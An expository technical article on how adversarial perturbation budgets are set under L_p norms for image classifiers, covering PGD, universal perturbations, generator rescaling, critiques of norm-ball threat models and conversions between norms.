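# Perturbation Budgets under L_p Norms and the Rescaling of Generator Outputs

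## Adversarial perturbations, generators and norms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model err. Most of the research concerns images. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes, shows a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner once noise too faint for a person to see is added. Researchers use such perturbations to measure how robust a model is, but the measurement means little unless they fix in advance how large a change the attacker may make. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. In most work it caps the perturbation's L_p norm, a standard measure of a vector's size and a rough proxy for visibility. Some attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. Others train a second neural network, a generator, to produce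 perturbations, and a further step must then bring its output within the budget.

### Images, classifiers and errors

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image of height h and width w with c channels has n = h × w × c numbers. Many classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three channels (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers. Images in the CIFAR-10 dataset have 3,072. An image written as a vector x is a point in n-dimensional space, so the distance between two images can be measured.

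A classifier is a function that assigns a label to such a vector. A neural network classifier usually ends in a softmax function, which gives each class a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest number. A perturbation δ is a vector with n entries, like the image x, and adding it to the image gives the altered image x + δ.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives x + δ any incorrect label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class t that the attacker chose beforehand. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat the untargeted attack as weaker and do not consider it further, because an attacker with a good targeted method can run it for every wrong class and keep the result closest to x.

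The direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports small adversarial perturbations for most images tested on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet50. The experimenters then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was ten times the size of the adversarial perturbation. At most 2.5% of the images produced an error under any of the 2,000.

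Attackers usually report a fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when they add the perturbation. The new label is compared with the model's earlier prediction, so an image the model had already misclassified still counts as fooled if it moves to a different wrong label. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the term for the share of examples fooling one model that also fool a different model. Rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

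### Norms and norm balls

For p of 1 or more, the L_p norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

As p grows, the largest entry in absolute value increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit only that entry counts. In the perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0, 12), for example, that entry is 12 grey levels, where a grey level is one step on the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit colour channel.

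- L_1 is the sum of the absolute entries, Σ|δ_i|: 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19.
- L_2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σδ_i²): √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = √169 = 13.
- L_∞ is the largest absolute entry, max|δ_i|: 12.
- L_0 is the number of entries that are not zero: 3.

The formula does not cover L_0, which is not strictly a norm because it does not scale with δ. Doubling every entry of δ doubles the other three values but leaves the L_0 count at 3. The count also depends on whether one counts pixels or individual entries. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds 1 to their total rather than 3.

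The four measures rank perturbations differently. The vector (6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5) has the same L_2 norm as the example, 13, but its L_∞ norm is only 6.5 and its L_1 norm is 26.

A norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. For a perturbation with two entries, δ₁ and δ₂, the ball can be drawn in the plane with one entry on each axis. The L_2 ball is a disc of radius ε centered at the origin. The L_∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes, since each entry can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the other. The L_1 ball is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance ε from the origin. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square. An L_0 budget of one changed entry allows every point on the two axes, however far from the origin, because L_0 does not limit the size of the change.

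An attacker could look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that this minimum is hard to find exactly for a deep network. Attackers therefore often fix a norm ball around the input and search inside it.

### Two pixel scales

Image files commonly store each channel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Neural-network code often divides these values by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. This also divides the L_1, L_2 and L_∞ norms of a perturbation by 255, but leaves L_0 unchanged. L_∞ budgets of 8 and 10 grey levels therefore become 8/255 (about 0.031) and 10/255 (about 0.039), and an L_2 budget of 2,000 becomes 2,000/255 (about 7.84).

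The L_2 norm of 2,000 can exceed 255, the largest value an entry can take, because it is the length of a vector with 150,528 entries. If every entry changed by the same amount, each change would be about 5.2 grey levels.

Papers use different pixel scales, and some use more than one. Carlini and Wagner report every distance on the 0 to 1 scale, so turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white counts as 1. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, define images as vectors of values between 0 and 1 but state their budgets, 2,000 for L_2 and 10 for L_∞, on the 0 to 255 scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, an L_∞ budget of 10 would let the attacker replace the image with any other. Recent papers often make the scale clear by writing the budget as a fraction. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace generated images to their source,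 tests L_∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 over 255, where the numerator is the number of grey levels. Some papers still use bare decimals, such as *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which gives the step of one attack as 0.015, a little under 4 grey levels.

### Following the gradient on each image

Training a classifier changes its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each of the image's n entries, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

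A linear model, worked through in the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues, shows how small changes to many entries of an image can add up to a large change in the output. The model's output is w·x, the sum of the image's entries multiplied by their weights, so a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. Under an L_∞ budget of ε, the attacker gets the largest change by moving every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the output by ε times the L_1 norm of w. With 150,528 weights of average absolute size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the output shifts by about 47, although each entry moves by only about 0.031.

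Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances many of them behave roughly as if they were. The fast gradient sign method relies on this. It puts the gradient in the place of w and takes one step, δ = ε · sign(∇ loss). Where the network bends within the budget, one step can miss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

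Here L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point in the set by Euclidean distance. For an L_∞ ball of radius ε, the projection clips each entry of the perturbation to the range [−ε, ε].

Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels, the step size is 2, the perturbation so far is (7, −8, 3, 0), and the gradient has signs (+, −, −, +). The step changes the perturbation to (9, −10, 1, 2), and clipping it to the budget gives (8, −8, 1, 2). The attack then computes a new gradient at the new point and repeats. Implementations usually clip a second time, as the formula in the *Retina gap junctions* paper does. The inner clip enforces the budget, and the outer clip keeps the image's values between 0 and 1.

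PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so attackers often run it from several random starting points in the ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD this way about 100,000 times on classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They found many separate maxima with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated, higher maxima might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

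It requires a new search for each image. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* uses 30 steps of size ε/10, and each step takes a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

### Universal perturbations and generators

The perturbations that PGD finds are image-dependent, meaning that each is made for one image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the model's label on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea, with an algorithm that starts from δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current δ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it, and projects the sum back onto the norm ball. It stops once the fooling rate on the set is high enough. With 10,000 training images and an L_∞ budget of 10 grey levels,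 the resulting perturbations fooled six ImageNet classifiers, all from 2015 or earlier, on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 held-out images.

A generator can produce perturbations of both kinds. The attacker trains it once, and it then needs a single forward pass, with no gradients, for each new perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues set out the design in a form that later work has largely kept:

1. The input to the generator is the image x, for an image-dependent perturbation. For a universal one it is a fixed pattern of n random numbers between 0 and 1.
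2. The generator turns its input into a raw output, a vector of n numbers that may be far too large.
3. Rescaling multiplies the raw output by min(1, ε/‖raw output‖_p). If the norm is above ε, this brings it down to ε exactly. A smaller raw output stays as it is.
4. Addition gives the perturbed image x + δ.
5. Range clipping cuts the sum to valid pixel values. A channel at 250 with 10 added ends at 255.
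6. The target model, with its weights frozen, computes class probabilities for the clipped image.
7. A loss scores the result, and it is low when the attack works.

The loss is based on cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that label. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the cross-entropy with the correct label, which decreases as that label becomes less probable. For targeted attacks, they use the logarithm of the cross-entropy with the chosen class t, which decreases as t becomes more probable. During training, the gradient of the loss passes back through the target model, the clipping, the addition and the rescaling to the generator, and only the generator's weights change.

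After training, the attacker no longer needs the target model. Generating an image-dependent perturbation then takes milliseconds. A universal perturbation requires only one pass through the generator, after which the attacker stores δ and adds it to each new image. A new random input pattern can produce a new universal perturbation, so one generator can supply many.

Other generators follow the same order of steps but differ in their parts, mainly in how they meet the budget. According to *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), Hayes and Danezis's Universal Adversarial Network starts from 100 random numbers instead of a full-sized pattern, and its loss penalizes the norm of the scaled perturbation. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series classifiers, passes the raw output through a smooth squashing function (tanh) during training and keeps only the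 sign of each entry after training.

The evidence is mixed on whether attacks that use a generator are stronger than those that don't. For universal perturbations with an L_∞ budget of 10, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator reached a fooling rate of 83.7% on the classifier VGG16, against 78.8% for the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. With an L_2 budget of 2,000, the generator did better on two classifiers but much worse on a third, ResNet-152 (79.5% against 88.5%). These comparisons don't separate the effect of the generator from that of the loss function. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) used the same set of losses to train a generator and to optimise the perturbation directly, and found no significant difference in fooling rate.

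## Why perturbations are bounded, and why by a norm

If an attacker could change an image in any way, they could replace a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner. The classifier's label would change from pig to airliner. This would count as a success in the fooling rate, even though both labels are correct. A robustness test therefore needs a rule that limits the attacker to changes that preserve the correct label.

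In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* that an attacker has made so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Here f is the classifier and O is an oracle, an imagined function that gives every image its true label, or a "garbage" label if no class fits. This ideal definition, from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), does not involve distance, but nobody can compute O. For photographs, the closest substitute is to ask people, one image at a time. Researchers therefore use a condition they can compute, ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) presents this norm bound as an approximation to a condition on the oracle's answer.

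A limit also makes robustness claims testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a claim that a model is robust means little without a stated attacker. If the attacker is unspecified, either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one would.

### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

The paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples" set no budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label t:

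$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label t, and searched over the weight. This procedure determined the perturbation's size, which they then measured. Over 64 examples on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the root-mean-square change per entry averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. They assumed that so small a change cannot alter what an image shows, and did not specify how large a change could.

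*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes that gap and suggests comparing L_2 perturbations with the average L_2 distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the opposite class. If a perturbation much smaller than this distance changes the model's label, the model is probably at fault.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead fixed the size of the perturbation and looked for the one that would raise the loss most, which led them to the fast gradient sign method. They measured size by the L_∞ norm and justified this choice by the limited precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards differences finer than one grey level, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation if every entry is smaller than that. This argument applies to each entry separately, so the L_∞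 norm fits it, because that norm depends only on the entry largest in magnitude.

The sensor argument supports only tiny budgets. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used ε = 0.007 in its ImageNet example, to match the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding. On MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, it used 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, and a footnote justifies this larger budget on different grounds. Each MNIST pixel roughly means ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with an error of 0.25 either way, as human readers do. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L_∞ on sensor grounds "reasonable but arbitrary", since what people notice also depends on how many pixels change.

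Both formulations are still in use, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses them side by side. They are closely related. Let d(x) be the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on x. At a budget of ε, the model withstands every allowed perturbation on exactly those images where d(x) is greater than ε. For five images with d = 2, 3, 5, 9 and 12 grey levels, the average smallest perturbation is 6.2. The model is robust on three of the five images (60%) at a budget of 4, and on two (40%) at a budget of 8. Each budget gives one point on the curve of this percentage against ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, propose publishing the whole curve because they regard both ε and the norm as "somewhat arbitrary choices".

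Most researchers bound perturbations around a single data point. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may add any perturbation with an L_p norm up to ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the same setup, with an L_∞ budget of 8/255. It defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. An actual attack can miss some of those perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A budget of 8 grey levels is well above the precision of an 8-bit file, so it needs a justification other than sensor precision.

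### What a norm makes possible

Researchers use norms partly out of habit. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. In half of those 27, the researchers chose pixel norms because other papers had used them, and in another fifth they assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

The main reason to bound perturbations by a norm is that perturbed images can then be labeled automatically. An attack can produce thousands of new images, and having people label them all would be slow and expensive. If ε is small enough that no perturbation in the norm ball changes the true class, each perturbed image inherits the label of its original, and a computer can mark the model's answers. Goodfellow and colleagues described this idea in 2014 as a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby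 points.

Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the budget should be as large as possible without changing any label, so that the test covers as much of the input space as it can. The perturbation therefore does not need to be imperceptible.

A norm bound is easy to check by subtracting the original image from the altered one, taking the norm of the difference and comparing it with ε. Gilmer and colleagues would prefer rules about content, but concede that no obvious function can determine whether a transformation has preserved it.

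Norm balls are also convenient for algorithms. A PGD step often leaves the allowed set, but projecting back onto it takes little computation. The projection clips the perturbation δ for L_∞ and multiplies it by a scalar for L_2. Rescaling a generator's output works because ‖aδ‖ = a‖δ‖ for any a ≥ 0, so the norm scales with the perturbation. Perceived distance is less convenient because, as Göpfert and colleagues note, people's ability to detect a change depends on the underlying image, and no norm of δ alone can express that dependence.

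Two groups can compare their results when they use the same norm and ε. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark, repeats the criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested defences under limits they were not trained for and with excessively large perturbations. The stated limit also applies to attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist L_2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5. An attack with a small L_∞ norm may show that the defence has limited use, but it refutes the claim only if it also meets the L_2 limit.

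A norm bound also allows proofs. Take a linear classifier whose label depends on the sign of w·x + b. The L_∞ distance from x to the point where the sign changes is

$$d_\infty(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

With 150,528 weights of average absolute size 0.01, ‖w‖_1 is about 1,505. If the output is 60, the distance is about 0.040, or 10 grey levels, so no perturbation within a budget of 8 grey levels can change the label, whatever attack produces it. Certified defences seek the same kind of guarantee for deep networks.

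### Similar images outside the ball, different images inside it

Everything above depends on the copied labels being right. The norm ball is an imperfect replacement for the oracle because it leaves out some images that share x's true label and includes some that have a different one.

First, an image can look the same as x yet lie far outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a picture shifted by one pixel. Suppose a 224 × 224 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, and the edge moves one pixel to the right. One column of 224 pixels goes from white to black, which changes 672 entries by 255 each. The difference has an L_∞ norm of 255 and an L_2 norm of about 6,610. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but both norms are far over the budgets Poursaeed and colleagues set for their generator, which were 10 for L_∞ and 2,000 for L_2. Borji (2022), in *Is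 current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same point about slight rotations. He would drop the distance limit and call x′ adversarial whenever it keeps the true label of x and the model gets it wrong. That definition covers far more cases, but it again requires an oracle to give the true label of x′.

Second, a perturbation inside the ball can remove the object that defines the class. A perturbation with an L_2 norm of about 1,732, within the budget of 2,000, can erase a 20 × 20 pixel object that differs from its background by 50 grey levels in every channel. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, at an L_2 norm of 19 (evidently with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale). Random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A classifier should ignore the noise and respond to the pineapple,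 but a rule based only on the norm cannot distinguish them.

If the ball leaves out harmless changes such as the shift, the test is incomplete, but any errors it finds are still real. The scoring becomes wrong when the ball includes changes that alter the true class, because a model that correctly reports the pineapple is then marked as mistaken.

Choosing ε well does not fully fix this. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the norm of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. At a budget below ε*(x), the copied labels are correct, but the model may still err on images of the same class that lie further than ε*(x) from x. At a budget above ε*(x), a model that never changes its answer inside the ball must misclassify at least one image there. For example, Goodfellow lists a 4 and a 9 from MNIST that are 0.76 apart in L_∞ norm. The image halfway between them is 0.38 from each,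 so with a budget of 0.4 the copying rule labels that image both 4 and 9.

A better distance would have to place every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classification. Anyone who had one could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example.

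### Models that keep their answer when the class has changed

To test how much this matters in practice, Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance adversarial examples, which are perturbations within the budget that change an image's true label without changing the model's prediction. Their algorithm takes an MNIST digit, searches the images of other classes for the closest match after small shifts and rotations, and uses that match to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the norm limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers gave the digit the same new label.

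| Budget (0 to 1 scale) | Altered by | Share that took a new label |
|---|---|---|
| L_0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | algorithm | 55% |
| L_∞ of 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
| L_∞ of 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L_∞ of 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| L_∞ of 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They then ran existing models on these images. One of them, by Zhang and colleagues, has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST under any L_∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but the model keeps its answer throughout the ball even on images where people now see a different digit.

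Training for robustness made the problem worse. On images perturbed within a budget of 0.3 whose human label had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD at the same budget never did. Across a series of models trained with PGD, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even models trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network.

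The percentages describe images built to change the class, so they don't measure how often an ordinary attack does so by accident. The budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are 77 and 102 grey levels, on simple pictures of digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations. For photographs, they cite individual cases from other work, such as an L_∞ perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and perturbations of 32/255 that blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. The study refutes the general assumption that a norm ball preserves labels, which is a reason to check each budget on each dataset. But none of its cases is as small as 8/255, so it does not show that this common CIFAR-10 budget is too large.

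### Whether real attackers face such a limit

Gilmer and colleagues object that the rules may not describe any real attacker. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but the audience will tolerate cropping. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Papers often cite subtly altered stop signs, but an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag.

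Gilmer and colleagues also tested the defended MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues outside its norm ball. At the time, nobody had broken the model within its L_∞ budget of 0.3. When they changed background pixels without limit but left each digit alone, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at random angles until the model made an error, which took a median of six tries.

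If a classifier gets some ordinary images wrong, an attacker may not need to alter anything and can submit unaltered images until one is misclassified. Many defences against norm-bounded perturbations make these ordinary errors more common. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly disagrees and thinks the right trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers will be present. In an ImageNet comparison that the paper reproduces, one defence is worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from an attacker of the kind tested.

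Defenders of the norm ball concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, call the L_p attacker "highly limited" and an imperfect match for real threats, but they argue that a model that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one. *RobustBench* likewise treats robustness to small L_p perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. Worst-case tests are also useful where no attacker exists. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but a deliberate search might find one.

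The two positions are mostly compatible. Gilmer and colleagues show that a high score inside the ball is poor evidence of security, and the 0% result is hard to dispute. The reply concerns low scores, and it holds if the real attacker can make the same small changes, among others. Someone uploading an image file can do this because they can set every pixel. A failure inside the ball is weaker evidence of insecurity against someone putting stickers on a road sign, who lacks that control.

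The reply also requires a budget small enough that no allowed change alters the true label. On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 allows changes that turn one digit into another. To pass the test on a digit, a model must keep its original answer even after such a change, which no good model should do.

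## Choosing the norm

Given the same model and image, an attacker with an L_∞ budget will change almost every entry slightly, while one with an L_1 budget will change a few entries a lot.

### The best attack on a linear score

Suppose the score is w·x, so a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ = Σw_iδ_i. The attacker wants the largest change the budget allows.

Under L_∞, the best attack is δ_i = ε · sign(w_i), the sign pattern used by the fast gradient sign method. Each term w_iδ_i of the sum then reaches its maximum, ε|w_i|, so the gain is ε‖w‖_1.

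Under L_2, the change equals ‖w‖_2‖δ‖_2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. It reaches its maximum, ε‖w‖_2, when δ = εw/‖w‖_2, the vector of length ε that points the same way as w.

Under L_1, a unit of change raises the score by at most the largest absolute weight. Hence w·δ ≤ max|w_i| · Σ|δ_i| ≤ ε‖w‖_∞, and the attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on the entry with that weight.

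In each case the gain is ε times some norm of w, called the dual norm. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives the definition for any norm:

$$\|w\|_\star=\sup_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\delta^\top w$$

The dual of L_p is L_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/∞ is taken to be 0. L_1 and L_∞ are therefore dual to each other, and L_2 is its own dual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives the best attack from Hölder's inequality, which includes all three bounds above as special cases.

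For the weights w = (3, −4, 0, 12) and a budget of 1, the best perturbations are:

| Norm | Best perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| L_∞ | (1, −1, 0, 1) | 19 |
| L_2 | (0.23, −0.31, 0, 0.92) | 13 |
| L_1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 12 |

The first entry has a quarter of the weight of the last. It gets the same change under L_∞, a quarter of the change under L_2, and none under L_1. Under L_∞, changing one entry leaves just as much budget for the rest, so the attacker can change every entry by the full amount allowed. Under L_2, each change counts toward the budget by its square, so many small changes use less of the budget than one large change with the same total. Under L_1, a change of one grey level uses the same amount of budget in any entry, so the attacker should put the whole change where the weight is greatest.

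Pixel values have a limited range, so an L_1 attacker usually changes more than one entry. The attacker pushes the entry with the largest weight to the end of its range, then the entry with the next largest, until the budget runs out. A common L_1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12 on the 0 to 1 scale, and using all of it requires changing at least 12 of the 3,072 entries. Under an L_0 budget of k entries, the attacker picks the k entries where weight times available range is largest.

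Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a small L_p attack of size ε raises a deep network's loss by about ε times the L_q norm of the gradient. This is only a first-order approximation, but the first-order term seemed to dominate at realistic attack sizes in their experiments.

Iterative attacks use the same three shapes. Under L_2, a PGD step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. Under L_1, the best step would move only one entry, so progress would be slow. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found ordinary PGD inefficient for this norm and designed a different attack. It moves only the entries whose gradients are above a chosen percentile, all by the same amount, and then projects back onto the L_1 ball.

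### Converting a budget from one norm to another

Let M be the L_∞ norm of δ, its largest absolute entry. The sum of squares includes M², so it is at least M². It has n terms, none larger than M², so it is at most nM². Taking square roots gives

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality is an equality when only one entry is nonzero, and the right when all entries have the same magnitude. The two bounds differ by a factor of √n, about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

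On such an image, an L_∞ budget of 10 grey levels allows an L_2 norm of up to 3,880. An L_2 budget of 2,000 allows a change of 5.2 grey levels to every entry, or a change of 255 to about 61 entries, roughly 20 pixels. Neither ball contains the other, because changing every entry by 10 uses nearly twice the L_2 budget, while changing a single entry by 255 exceeds the L_∞ budget by a factor of 25. Under the L_2 budget, an attacker can change up to 40,000 entries, or 27% of the image, by exactly 10 grey levels each.

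The meaning of these two budgets changes with image size. The sizes below are those of CIFAR-10, most ImageNet classifiers mentioned so far, and Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes larger inputs.

| Input, three channels | n | √n | Largest L_2 norm at L_∞ = 10 | Change per entry at L_2 = 2,000, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55 | 554 | 36.1 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 3,880 | 5.2 |
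| 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 518 | 5,179 | 3.9 |

An L_2 budget of 2,000 would be very large on CIFAR-10. It lets the attacker change 61 entries by 255 at any image size, but 61 entries are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.04% of a 224 × 224 one. To keep a change spread evenly over all entries at 5.2 grey levels, the budget would have to be about 286 on CIFAR-10 and 2,670 at 299 × 299. An L_2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the input size.

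Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest setting budgets by the rule ε_p = ε_∞ · n^(1/p), which keeps the average ratio of image to perturbation constant across norms and image sizes. Starting from 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the rule gives an L_2 budget of 1.74 and an L_1 budget of 96.4 on the 0 to 1 scale. The customary budgets are much smaller, 0.5 and 12. A good reason not to follow the rule is that it matches only perturbations spread evenly over the image. At 224 × 224 on the 0 to 255 scale, an L_2 budget of 3,880 matches an L_∞ budget of 10 for an even perturbation, but it also allows 231 entries to change by 255 each, so no conversion factor is right for both even and concentrated perturbations.

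An L_∞ budget limits each entry by the same amount at every resolution, but its effect on the model may still grow with resolution. In a linear model with typical starting weights of average size about 1/√n, the L_1 norm of w grows as √n and its L_2 norm stays roughly constant. The largest output change possible under a fixed L_∞ budget therefore grows by about a third from 224 × 224 to 299 × 299 images, while under a fixed L_2 budget it stays roughly the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for many standard networks before training. They found that it persists after both ordinary and robust training, but weakens with stronger regularization.

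For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve, because each point's distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w, which is the same for every point. Göpfert and colleagues show that this fails when the boundary is curved. They place points at an L_2 distance of 1 from a parabola, so all the points become vulnerable at the same L_2 budget. Their L_1 and L_∞ distances vary, so under those norms different groups of points become vulnerable at different budgets.

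At equal ε, robustness under L_∞ guarantees robustness under every other L_p norm with p of at least 1, because the L_∞ ball is the largest. This guarantee is nearly useless at the budgets people use. Robustness to an L_∞ budget of 10 grey levels guarantees robustness to an L_2 budget of only 10, while the L_2 budget in use is 2,000.

### Universal perturbations under L_2 and L_∞

Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators under both norms, and their universal perturbations look as the linear case would suggest. Under L_2, with VGG-16 as the target, the most noticeable feature is a bird-like pattern in the top left corner. Under L_∞, with VGG-19 as the target, the perturbation is spread over the whole image and uses the largest permitted change at each pixel. An L_2 budget allows a large change in one region if the rest of the image changes little, whereas an L_∞ budget limits each pixel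 separately, so a smaller change at one pixel does not allow a larger change at another.

The comparison is not a clean test of the norm, because the target model was different and so was the generator. Poursaeed and colleagues used a U-Net for L_2 and a ResNet generator for L_∞, two designs for networks that turn one image into another. They compared the fooling rates with those of the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at the same budgets:

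| Budget | Classifier | Generator | Iterative algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_2 = 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L_2 = 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L_2 = 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| L_∞ = 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| L_∞ = 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L_∞ = 10 | Inception | 82.7% | 78.9% |

The generator did worse than the iterative algorithm only on ResNet-152. There is no L_∞ result for the generator on that classifier, so one cannot tell whether the norm contributed. The Inception row is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the generator's result on Inception-v3 with the iterative algorithm's result on Inception-v1, an older network, and because the generator used a different loss function there than in the other rows. The 78.8% for VGG-16 differs slightly from the 78.3% in the original paper.

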